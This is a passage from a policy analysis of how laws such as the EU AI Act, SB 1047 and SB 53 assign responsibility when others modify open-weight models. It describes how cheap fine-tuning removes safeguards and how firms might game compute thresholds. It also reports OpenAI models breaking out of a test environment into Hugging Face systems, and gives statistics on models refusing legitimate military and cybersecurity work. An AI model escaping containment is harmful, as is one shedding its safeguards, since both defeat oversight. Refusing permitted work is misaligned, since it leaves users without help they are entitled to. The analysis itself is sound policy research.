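The guidelines do not settle who must keep a modified model compliant when the changes are small. The law firm Orrick, in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), reads them as implicitly leaving the original provider responsible, even for changes it did not make. The Blue Guide, the EU's manual on product rules, makes an exception for a firm that puts the modified model on the market under its own name.

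Nearly every specialist sells under its own name, so the exception could matter more than the rule. A firm with a finished product can fairly argue that it sells an AI system and that, under the guidelines, the upstream developer normally remains the provider of the model inside. This argument is not available to a firm that publishes its fine-tuned weights under a new name.

The guidelines also don't specify whether successive modifications count together toward the one-third threshold. A company that modifies a model every quarter, each time using a tenth of the original compute, would pass that threshold within a year if they do, though each round is well below it. Orrick advises modifiers to keep a running total.

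The firm also suggests that providers protect themselves by contract, requiring customers to report their fine-tuning, allow audits, limit their changes, and cover any resulting fines. A closed lab can write such terms into its agreements, but an open-weight developer has less freedom to do so because the EU's open-source exemption requires a licence that lets anyone modify the model freely. The Commission allows proportionate safety restrictions on use, but probably not a duty to report every modification or pay the developer's fines.

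An open developer's duties when someone else changes its model depend on how much computation went into training the original. Below 10²⁵ operations, an exempt developer has little documentation to update. Above that level, it must keep assessing risk, though it may never learn which modified versions exist.

A specialist can also become responsible for a model without modifying it. If a developer has clearly excluded its model from the EU market, a company that builds it into a product sold there becomes the model's provider. The company then has to answer for the original model, rather than having only the limited duties of a modifier.

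### California's vetoed alternative

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Newsom vetoed the following month, would have left far more of the responsibility with the original developer. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. A company that fine-tuned a covered model would have become the developer of a new one only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million on them. At DeepSeek's cost per operation, that much compute costs about $51 million, so the dollar test would have mattered only once compute became about five times cheaper.

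The bill treated a modified copy below those limits as a "derivative" of the original model. The original developer had to take reasonable care to prevent its model and the derivatives from causing critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. When testing the model, the developer had to consider what others might do by fine-tuning it or removing its safeguards. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative would cause such harm. Its duties to shut models down and report incidents applied only to copies it controlled.

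Under the bill, a developer could be penalized for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty was up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. The bill also voided contract terms that shifted this liability to customers, so the indemnities that Orrick recommends in Europe would have offered no protection from it.

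Critics thought SB 1047 would stop developers from publishing weights. The policy writer Dean Ball argued that an early version would "outlaw open models". A supporter of the bill replied in *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* that most open models are derivatives and would face no requirements. The supporter wrote that Meta would be responsible for the safety of a model built on Llama 3. The campaign for the bill added, in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, that a developer could still open-source any covered model if it tested the model before release and the results supported releasing it.

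The word "outlaw" was too strong, since even Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models of the time, took only 38 percent of the compute needed for coverage. But in replying, the supporter concedes much of Ball's point. Specialists would have been free of duties because those duties fell on Meta, which earns little from most derivatives and cannot see what their makers do. Such a developer might reasonably keep its largest models closed, and the exemption would then be of very little use to specialists.

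Legislators narrowed the bill several times. Under an early version, a dangerous capability counted against the original developer even if it appeared only after fine-tuning, according to a California State Senate analysis. That version did not clearly distinguish a derivative from a new model. A later version, described in a California State Assembly analysis, set the threshold between the two at 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the final version added the $10 million test. In *Guide to SB 1047*, a supporter told companies that the two dollar amounts were the main thing to know.

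The $10 million test introduced a drafting error. In the final text, a fine-tuned copy counts as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a $380 fine-tune produced neither a new covered model nor a derivative. The legislature almost certainly did not intend that, and the original developer's testing procedure still had to consider later modifications of any size. A court would have had to decide how far the other duties reached.

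### What SB 53 leaves unclear

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that the 2023 executive order that introduced the 10²⁶ threshold did not specify whether fine-tuning counted towards it. Under SB 53 it does count, at least when the same company trained the original model. According to the statute's text in AGORA, a developer must add the computing power used for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" to that of the original training run. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also reads the threshold as cumulative. A lab that pretrains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning therefore has a frontier model.

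Suppose one company does the pretraining and publishes the weights, and another does the reinforcement learning. Training the model still took 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations in total. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to reach the threshold, and neither company has. On this reading, the frontier model has no frontier developer, so nobody owes the transparency report. California could respond that the definition refers back to the rule for counting compute, which includes the original run, so the first company's compute counts toward the second company's total.

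That response would catch too many other firms. If an open-weight model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, a start-up that fine-tuned it for $380 would be treated as having used all of them and would become a frontier developer. Since the legislature wanted to spare smaller companies, a court would probably count only the compute each firm used itself. Two companies could then divide a large training run and both stay outside the law. Common ownership would not obviously change this, since SB 53 adds up affiliates' revenue but has no such rule for their compute.

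California's Department of Technology could propose a clearer definition in the yearly recommendations it must make from January 2027. The gap has little practical effect while the open models that specialists use, such as GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3, are well below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but it will matter more once an open-weight developer publishes a model near it.

### Does compute measure the risk of a modification?

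Compute measures how much training a firm did, but it is a poor guide to what the model learned. A small fine-tune can remove a model's refusals, while training on trillions more tokens of Finnish text might improve its Finnish without making it more dangerous. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists the removal of safeguards with little compute among the cases that a compute threshold misses, and notes that a firm can also stop training just below the threshold. A limit on the amount of fine-tuning data has the same two weaknesses. A downstream firm's revenue or headcount is easy to check but is poor evidence of what the firm did to the model.

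Fine-tuning can cause ordinary failures with little compute too. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, imagine a model that falsely accuses a law professor of a crime because its fine-tuning data happened to include several news reports of similar accusations at the same organisation. They also describe a car-insurance chatbot that discriminates against some applicants because it learned from a company's old decisions. In both cases the fault comes from the specialist's data, and a few million tokens might be enough to cause it.

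Hacker and Holweg propose a hybrid test that keeps a compute threshold but adds an assessment of whether the modification introduced or increased a risk. This test would cover a $380 fine-tune that removes safeguards. It would also require a specialist firm to examine the consequences of its changes before it knew whether it was a provider. They would offer small firms simpler ways to comply without reducing the firms' liability.

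One suggested way to find out who caused a fault is to keep the original model and run it and the modified version through the same tests. If only the modified version fails, the modification probably caused the fault. A specialist using open weights can do this easily because it can keep its own copy of the original, but a closed lab's customer needs the lab to keep the old version available.

The EU's existing test may already be closer to a hybrid than it looks. The guidelines call the one-third figure "indicative", and the underlying question is whether the change was significant. A modification that used little compute but sharply raised systemic risk could arguably meet that standard. The European Commission's *General FAQ* offers modifiers more reassurance by limiting provider status to exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute.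 Neither document is binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

### What the uncertainty costs a specialist

A firm that fine-tunes on a billion tokens can do the calculation for the compute test in a minute, and being wrong by a factor of ten would not change the result. The calculation does not settle harder questions, such as whether selling a model under a new name is enough to make the firm responsible for it, or whether a small change was "significant". *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (March 2026) described continuing uncertainty over which companies bear a provider's duties when several contribute to a product.

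Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that substantially modifies a model becomes its "manufacturer" under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, and so can be liable for defects. They want this status to match provider status under the AI Act exactly. If courts agree, a specialist that substantially modifies a model would face possible claims for damages as well as a documentation duty, and a firm with $20 million in sales would have good reason to keep its changes well below that threshold.

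A firm can avoid becoming responsible for a model by changing it less. The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems: a company that makes a "substantial modification" takes on the provider's duties. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how a company might adjust such a system's prompts instead of fine-tuning it, so that it can argue the change was not substantial, even where the effect on behaviour is the same. The company saves on compliance costs without making anyone safer, and its customers get a worse product if fine-tuning would have worked better.

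A firm may also avoid responsibility by having a closed lab do the training. When a customer fine-tunes a model through a lab's interface, the lab keeps the weights, and the Commission considers control of the weights an important factor in deciding who modified the model. A specialist that fine-tunes an open model on its own servers is the only party that could be held responsible for the change. The difference is only theoretical for most firms fine-tuning on a billion tokens, but a cautious buyer's lawyers may still prefer the closed model.

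## Duties that assume control after release

A firm held responsible for a model needs some control over it. Closed labs do much of their safety work after release, by monitoring how customers use a model and intervening when something goes wrong. An open-weight developer can do the same on its own service, but not on copies that other people run. In *Supporting Openness & Safety*, an article about recent California bills, Slater (2026) complains that policy proposals too often assume a single company makes a product, controls its distribution and governs what happens afterwards.

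### The duties compared

| Duty | Closed provider | Open-weight developer, once copies are out | Effect on the open developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model before release | Tests it with its safeguards in place | Also has to test what others could turn it into | Costs more |
| Monitor use | Reads its logs | Sees only its own service | Cannot meet it for other copies |
| Filter requests and answers | Runs filters on its own computers | Can publish a filter for others to use | Cannot enforce it |
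| Suspend users | Closes the account | Can go to court if the licence allows | Rarely works |
| Patch faults | Replaces the model for everyone | Publishes a new version | Reaches only users who switch |
| Withdraw the model | Stops offering it | Takes down its own files | Cannot meet it |
| Report incidents | Finds many of them in its logs | Hears of them from outsiders | Equal on paper, often lighter |
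| Keep safeguards in place | Controls every copy | Has to build them into the weights | Cannot guarantee it |
| Protect the weights from theft | Pays for security as long as the model is valuable | Has nothing left to protect | Costs less |

A closed provider pays for the staff and computing needed for monitoring, filtering and suspending users, while an open-weight developer avoids that expense for every copy it doesn't host. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a survey in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, notes that a developer can release filters alongside the weights but that users can trivially disable them. Hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks could take over these tasks for their own customers. Only people who run a model on their own hardware would then remain outside these controls, but they include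 companies that chose open weights so that nobody else would see their data.

The difference between closed and open-weight models is clearest in patching. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month and which OpenAI could not recall.

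A patched version of an open model also does little for users of models adapted from the old one. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), fine-tuned versions of other models accounted for 21 percent of Hugging Face downloads, and models modified at least twice accounted for 7 percent. A specialist firm that has tuned the old version has to repeat its tuning and testing to benefit from the patch. It may prefer to wait, since it chose open weights partly so that it could keep a model unchanged.

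A developer can reduce the need for withdrawal by releasing in stages. It first offers the model as a service, watches for misuse, and publishes the weights only if it finds nothing alarming. This trial period delays the release of the weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days behind the closed frontier, so a three-month trial would have more than doubled its lag. Casper and colleagues also discuss an intermediate stage, in which users run part of the model themselves and the rest stays on the developer's server until the full release. The model is slower at this stage because the two parts must communicate throughout each answer, and users still cannot run it independently.

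Every frontier developer in California has the same 15 days to report an incident, but the duty is lighter in practice for open-weight developers because they may never hear about misuse that a closed lab would find in its logs and have to report. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that state laws don't specify what investigation must follow an incident or what evidence a developer must keep. If legislators required usage logs to address this, open-weight developers couldn't comply for copies they don't host.

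Some incidents happen while the developer still has full control of the model. In July 2026, during one of OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests, its models broke out of the test environment and into some of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the EU's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. An open-weight developer could have filed the same report about a model it had not yet released.

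Existing laws avoid some of these problems. The American states let large developers write their own safety frameworks, so an open developer need not promise to monitor anyone. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, acknowledges that open developers can hardly monitor misuse after release. Özcan and colleagues report that the Code encourages them to build in safeguards before release, document their models clearly and warn downstream users. This approach relies mostly on safeguards that stay with the model when somebody copies it.

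### How long trained safeguards last

Researchers measure how well a trained safeguard resists fine-tuning by counting the steps, or small updates to the weights, needed to undo it. Casper and colleagues report that hostile fine-tuning has consistently undone even the best safety training within dozens of steps.

Tamper-resistant training tries to make a model's safeguards harder to remove, for example by attacking the model during training so that it learns to resist similar attacks later. Researchers who invent these methods often report that their models resisted fine-tuning on thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers tested the methods, the most durable ones lasted only several hundred fine-tuning steps. Methods that withstand more tampering tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, which a developer competing for customers can't easily accept.

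Removing safeguards does not have to make a model less useful. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how, before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version of it to stop refusing requests. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

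Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users damaged a model's safety training through ordinary fine-tuning, and standard evaluations often failed to detect the damage. A specialist firm required to keep the original safeguards would therefore need to retest its model after every round of tuning, even rounds unrelated to safety. If a fine-tune costs $380, the tests could easily cost more than the training.

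Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make harmful modification sufficiently difficult. A law requiring permanent safeguards would therefore amount to a ban on publishing weights. Developers could meet a requirement for reasonable resistance to harmful modification, but regulators would first need a standard test of resistance, and none exists yet.

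### Modified models on public hubs

Many people exploit this weakness. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also counts 8,164 compressed copies, which run more easily on ordinary computers. The researchers found 17,727 candidates, largely through keyword searches, and used an AI model to sort them. They would have missed models whose makers did not advertise that the safeguards were gone.

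*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) had earlier found a similar total of 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 language models on the site, or about 1.7 percent. Hugging Face had flagged only 1,916 of them as violating its content policy.

*Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026, so the models that 10a Labs found were less than half a percent of the total. Most people who modify open models are doing something else, and a rule that discouraged all modification would mainly affect them.

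Producers published about 89 originals a month before a tool that automated the work came out in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055, which suggests that lack of skill had kept some people from doing the work before.

The copies matter more than the originals for a duty to withdraw a model. Other users posted about 1,800 compressed copies of one producer's 192 originals, more than nine for each original. If Hugging Face deleted the producer's account, most of the copies would remain, and some would also be on other sites. Three accounts posted 52 percent of all the copies. One of the three, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. Hosting sites can therefore make these models harder to find, which the original developer cannot do.

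10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the software-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended such models. It classed 411 of them, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious, meaning their purpose was hacking, fraud or something similar. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The study did not measure how many people used the applications to cause harm, or whether those people could have done the same with other tools, so it does not show how much risk the applications add.

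### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

A developer can also try to prevent a model from learning dangerous knowledge, so that it has none to reveal if it stops refusing requests. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text.

The researchers filtered the text in two stages. A program first searched for documents with at least two terms from a list drawn from biology papers. More than 90 percent of documents had fewer and went straight into the training data. A small AI classifier then screened the rest and removed those it classified as dangerous. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search had flagged, about 8 percent of the pretraining text.

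The researchers measured the effect with multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. The filtered models did poorly on these questions but matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models substantially resisted this through 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as models protected only by later training withstood.

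Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing operations needed for training, but this figure understates the cost because the chips ran less efficiently during filtering than during training. The filtering run occupied 80 Nvidia H100 chips for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours. If the time grows in proportion to the text, filtering DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens would take about 77,000 chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that is about $155,000, or 3 percent of the $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave as the cost of renting chips for training, so a company that can afford pretraining can also afford filtering.

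A specialist firm cannot buy the protection of data filtering at any reasonable price, because filtering has to happen before pretraining, so the firm depends on the original developer's choice. If that developer filtered strictly, a vaccine specialist may find the model weak in the subjects it needs. A closed lab can leave the knowledge in and offer it only to customers it has checked. Filtering, the best safeguard for open models, may therefore also give closed models an advantage in biology.

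These results have limits. The largest experiment used about 1/140 of DeepSeek-V3's training compute, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, would need much heavier filtering. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information that somebody supplied, for instance through a search tool. Another safeguard helped against this, but no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information.

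Overcoming the resistance is also cheaper than it sounds. Fine-tuning a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens takes 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which costs about $20 at DeepSeek's cost per operation. Casper and colleagues likewise estimate that such attacks may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting the right text could be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computing, but they say nobody knows how big an obstacle it is.

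OpenAI had less success with a milder version of filtering. For gpt-oss, it reused filters against dangerous biology and roughly halved the weight of several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the same reduction, and found no clear difference in biology. Halving a subject's share of the data is a much weaker measure than removing it, which may explain the weaker result. Casper and colleagues think filtering works best for whole scientific fields and poorly for general tendencies such as toxicity. It is still unclear whether filtering can separate attack from defence in cybersecurity, where both need much the same knowledge.

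### OpenAI's worst-case test

An open developer can't prevent others from modifying its model, but it can try to find out before release how dangerous a modified version would be. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b in 2025. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but unable to train such a model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they used OpenAI's own best training methods to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

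For biology, the researchers gave gpt-oss a web browser and trained it on specialist tasks. They compared it with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests, and with three open models from Chinese labs. The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. In separate tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with a browser. In cybersecurity it did worse than o3.

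OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, the point at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI released the gpt-oss weights after its internal safety advisers reviewed the results and concluded that the modified gpt-oss was also below that level, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as the unmodified gpt-oss.

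The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models in the same way, so they compared the worst case for gpt-oss with the ordinary case for the others. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was, which strengthens the conclusion that it added little. A more serious limit is that the result covers only the models of 2025 and provides no evidence about much stronger open models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

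The test also shows how the same danger level can affect open and closed developers differently. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product from the same summer, as High in biology and sold it with additional safeguards. An open developer whose model reached the same level could not rely on filters and account checks to reduce the risk. A rule that allows dangerous abilities behind adequate safeguards therefore restricts what open developers can sell more than what closed developers can, even though its wording is the same for everyone.

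Open developers can meet a duty to run worst-case tests, but it costs them more than it costs closed labs. If a smaller developer spent $1 million on computing for such a test, that would equal 18 percent of DeepSeek-V3's chip rental. A closed lab mostly has to test the model its customers will use. It needs the worst-case test only if it lets customers fine-tune the model or fears that somebody will steal the weights. As far as Casper and colleagues knew in March 2026, gpt-oss was still the only leading open model whose developer had reported worst-case tests before release.

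### Irreversible release and marginal risk

The case for treating open models more strictly starts with the fact that nobody can take back a release. An open developer has to judge the dangers correctly beforehand because, unlike a closed lab, it can't correct a mistake afterward. Özcan and colleagues argue that the dangers may become clear only after a major misuse, which could turn the public against open models altogether. They want conditions to tighten as models become more capable, possibly limiting access to verified users in the most sensitive fields.

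Opponents reply that a release should be judged only by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) presents a strong version of this view. It concedes that open models may be impossible to withdraw, but finds little evidence that they have materially increased catastrophic risk. Attackers also face obstacles outside the model, such as companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. The article argues that governments should permit powerful open models unless there is good evidence against them, because closed developers can comply more easily with uncertain liability and licensing rules. However, its claim that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages dates from August 2025 and needs new evidence before it can be applied to the models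 of late 2026.

The two arguments concern different parts of the same calculation:

added harm = (daily harm with the model − daily harm without it) × days until someone can stop it

Developers cannot recall open weights after release, so any harm the model adds can last longer. Suppose a closed lab discovers a danger after 30 days and withdraws its model, while copies of an equally dangerous open model stay in use for two years. The harm from the open model lasts about 24 times as long. But if an equally capable open model was already available, the new release adds almost no harm, and multiplying that by 24 changes little. Irreversibility therefore matters most when a release is much more capable than every earlier open model.

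A purely marginal test has its own weakness because each release raises the baseline for the next. If ten models each score three points higher than the one before on a test of dangerous knowledge, no single release adds much, yet the tenth is 30 points above the starting point. Özcan and colleagues make this criticism of OpenAI, calling its comparison a "moving target" without external oversight. OpenAI also based its decision on a check of gpt-oss against the fixed High level, but it set that level and judged the results itself.

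The choice of test also affects competition among open developers. Under a marginal test, the developer with the most capable open model has to show that its next model is safe, while developers behind it can release fairly freely. This helps new firms catch up but gives them less reason to take the lead. A fixed limit applies equally to leaders and followers, but once open models reach it, no newcomer can publish a competitive one, regardless of what is already available.

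The two sides are closer on testing than on release. The AI Frontiers article would accept a requirement for outside evaluation before release and a documented decision that considers foreseeable risks. Özcan and colleagues want common standards for much the same purpose. The two sides disagree about what should happen when evidence is limited, and therefore about whether an authority should be able to stop a release.

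### How California redrafted two laws

Some duties conflict with open development only because of how legislators wrote them. Slater argues that obligations should depend on what a company knows and controls, and gives the example of California's Digital Age Assurance Act, AB 1043. The 2025 law requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age during account setup and pass an age range to apps. This is practical for Apple or Microsoft, but volunteers maintain many versions of Linux, the main open-source operating system, and some versions have no central accounts. The law also seemed to make people who had contributed code responsible for compliance.

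Open-source organisations, developers and users objected, and legislators responded with a second bill, AB 1856. The bill limits the duties to complete consumer applications and operating systems, and excludes anyone who distributes an operating system or application under a licence that lets recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. Colorado took a similar approach. The exclusion is simple to apply, but it uses the licence as a stand-in for lack of control, so a large company with the means to comply could qualify by choosing such a licence.

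The other case, California's AI Transparency Act, applies directly to AI models. The Act took effect in August 2026 and requires developers to put a hidden, machine-readable mark in images, video and audio that their systems generate. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the original text required developers to bind licensees by contract to preserve a system's ability to add the mark. If a developer knew that a licensee had removed this ability, it had to revoke the licence.

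GitHub, Black Forest Labs, Hugging Face and Mozilla objected that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable so that others can safely build on the work. They asked California to follow the EU's code on labelling AI content, which requires only a notice in the documentation. They argued that the public would lose little protection, because firms that modify and deploy a model were already subject to the law.

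Legislators changed the Act through SB 1000. Amendments on 9 June 2026 limited the duty to "identifiable" licensees and stated that developers need not monitor or investigate what licensees do. The final law, enacted on 30 September, also removed the duty to revoke. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that a developer who knows of a violation now has 72 hours either to end the licensee's permission or to notify the licensee. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and must report back. If the licensee does neither, the developer must tell the attorney general. An open-weight developer can meet these duties without revoking a licence.

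The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that works on open-source licensing, did not think the original duty was a problem, and published a template letter for people to send to their state senators. In it, the Conservancy accused the companies of misreading open-source licences to oppose a law they disliked, and said none of them had released a complete generative AI system under such a licence. It also pointed to clauses in the General Public License, a widely used open-source licence, that already deal with conflicting legal obligations. The companies may have overstated the conflict, but the final wording at least means small developers won't have to go to court to find out whether it exists.

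Changing the wording required people who understood both software licensing and legislation. Slater calls this a capacity gap, since legislators need such help on many bills at once. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, can pay for policy staff. A start-up with ten engineers probably relies on larger companies to notice the problem, though those companies' interests may differ from its own on other parts of a bill.

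SB 1000 illustrates that risk. The Act previously covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000 removes that threshold and covers anyone who makes a generative AI system publicly accessible in California. A small developer of an open image model therefore escaped the revocation duty but may now have to comply with the Act's other duties. It can point users to someone else's verification tool, which reduces the cost. The hidden mark must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible, but it is unclear what this requires when users can change the software that adds the mark. When the Act took effect, the penalty was $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately, according to TechInformed. At that rate, a developer that misjudged what was feasible would owe $150,000 after 30 days.

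## Specialist firms and unaligned base models

When an open-weight developer trains safeguards into a model, every specialist firm that builds on the model inherits them. Most of these firms have little reason to object, since a tool for reading contracts, for example, rarely needs to discuss weapons. But soldiers, laboratory staff and penetration testers (who break into a client's systems to find weaknesses) routinely ask questions that resemble the ones models learn to refuse, so firms that serve them may prefer a base model or one with little alignment training.

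### Why a firm might want less alignment training

Security analysts have to ask how malware avoids detection, and toxicologists have to ask what dose kills. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private program for common vulnerabilities. The program's owner and somebody preparing a break-in could make this request in identical words. A developer that trains its model to refuse such requests also turns away the owner.

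An aligned model also comes with its developer's decisions about which subjects are sensitive, when to add a warning and how to treat disputed questions. A firm may want to make those decisions itself, or may dislike the model's writing style. For example, a company that makes software for novelists has little use for an assistant's tidy paragraphs, and if it starts with an aligned model, it first has to train the model not to write that way.

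Firms want control over their data and costs too, but any open-weight model gives them that, aligned or not. With a base model, the firm also has to do the missing training itself. For many small firms, that is probably a bigger burden than putting up with some refusals.

### How often models refuse legitimate work

FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, had US Army veterans write 221 questions and put them to 31 public models. The questions were realistic ones that soldiers often ask and that a model might consider unsafe. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused 98.2 percent of them. Other models varied widely:

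| Model | Weights | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 66.7% | 25.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Open | 54.3% | 42.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Closed | 46.6% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 38.0% | 60.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 22.3% | 73.5% |
| GPT 5.2 | Closed | 4.2% | 95.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 2.9% | 96.7% |

In the remaining cases the model gave a vague answer, lacked the information or returned nothing. Refusals depended more on the developer than on whether the weights were open. OpenAI's closed GPT 5.2 and open gpt-oss-120b both refused more than 95 percent of the questions. A specialist can therefore avoid many refusals by choosing a different aligned model.

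These rates do not show how often models refuse military requests in practice. The researchers picked questions that models were likely to refuse, and they work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and benefits from the finding. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of how well models apply military rules, found far fewer refusals. DeepSeek R1 refused 1.3 percent of the test's questions, and the highest rate for any model was 1.7 percent. The refusals tended to be on serious questions, such as when soldiers may open fire and how they must treat detainees.

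The evidence from cybersecurity is better because the prompts came from people in the middle of a task. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 prompts from a US college competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, yet the three models tested, all from 2024, failed to help with 12.2 percent, counting vague advice as well as outright refusals. The rate was 19.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2 percent for GPT-4o and 6.6 percent for the open model Llama 3.3 70B. By task, the rate ranged from zero for reading logs to 43.8 percent for closing off a system's weak points.

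The models refused students more often when they said they had permission. They refused 21.8 percent of prompts with a statement such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side) and 11.6 percent of prompts without one. When the researchers removed the statements from the first group of prompts, the refusal rate fell to 13.7 percent. Attackers can type the same words, so developers have some reason to distrust such statements. Checking users' identities outside the conversation would be better.

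Much of the blocking in late 2026 is deliberate. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its public models have safeguards that "block most cyber work". In September a filter interrupted the IT blogger van de Meer's session with Claude Opus 5.5, and the weaker Opus 4.8 took over. Van de Meer's *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that such filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so the user's question may not be the cause. A firm that runs an open model on its own servers avoids these filters, but not the refusals the developer trained into the weights.

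### Whether alignment training lowers performance

Some firms also worry that alignment training makes a model worse at other tasks. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax, or the safety tax when it comes from safety training in particular. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer:

Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

Here J is the model's score on reasoning tasks, θ₀ is its weights before safety training, and θ is its weights afterwards. The tax is the size of the drop if Δ is negative, and zero otherwise.

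Safety training can greatly reduce a model's reasoning accuracy. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that two reasoning models, one of them a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters, each lost about 15 points of accuracy on reasoning tests after being trained to refuse harmful requests. Training on another set of safety data reduced accuracy less, but it also improved safety less.

In other cases the effect is small, and on some tests alignment helps. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports tests of one alignment method on the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Raising the strength of alignment from zero to 2 lowered Llama's score on school mathematics only from 57.0 to 54.7, but lowered Qwen's from 82.2 to 65.5. General knowledge scores changed by about two points or less, and truthfulness scores rose by seven points for Llama and five for Qwen.

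Developers can reduce the tax in several ways, such as using shorter reasoning examples in safety training and freezing the weights that matter most for reasoning (*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, 2026). *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that earlier methods still left a slight loss. Despite any remaining safety tax, the leading closed labs' aligned models outscore open ones on Raschka's composite measure.

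The safety tax, meaning the skill a model loses through safety training, is also a weak reason to choose a base model. The studies of reasoning models compare a skilled model before and after safety training, but a base model has not yet acquired many of those skills. A firm that wants to avoid the tax needs a model that has been trained in those skills but not trained to refuse requests.

### Which models specialists start from

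EdgeRunner has built military models on two open models that were already aligned. FitzGerald and colleagues found that EdgeRunner 20B, built on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, refused 96.7 percent of the veterans' questions. The original model refused 97.0 percent, so training it for military work had barely affected its refusals. EdgeRunner Medium, built on Mistral Small 3.2, refused 33.8 percent.

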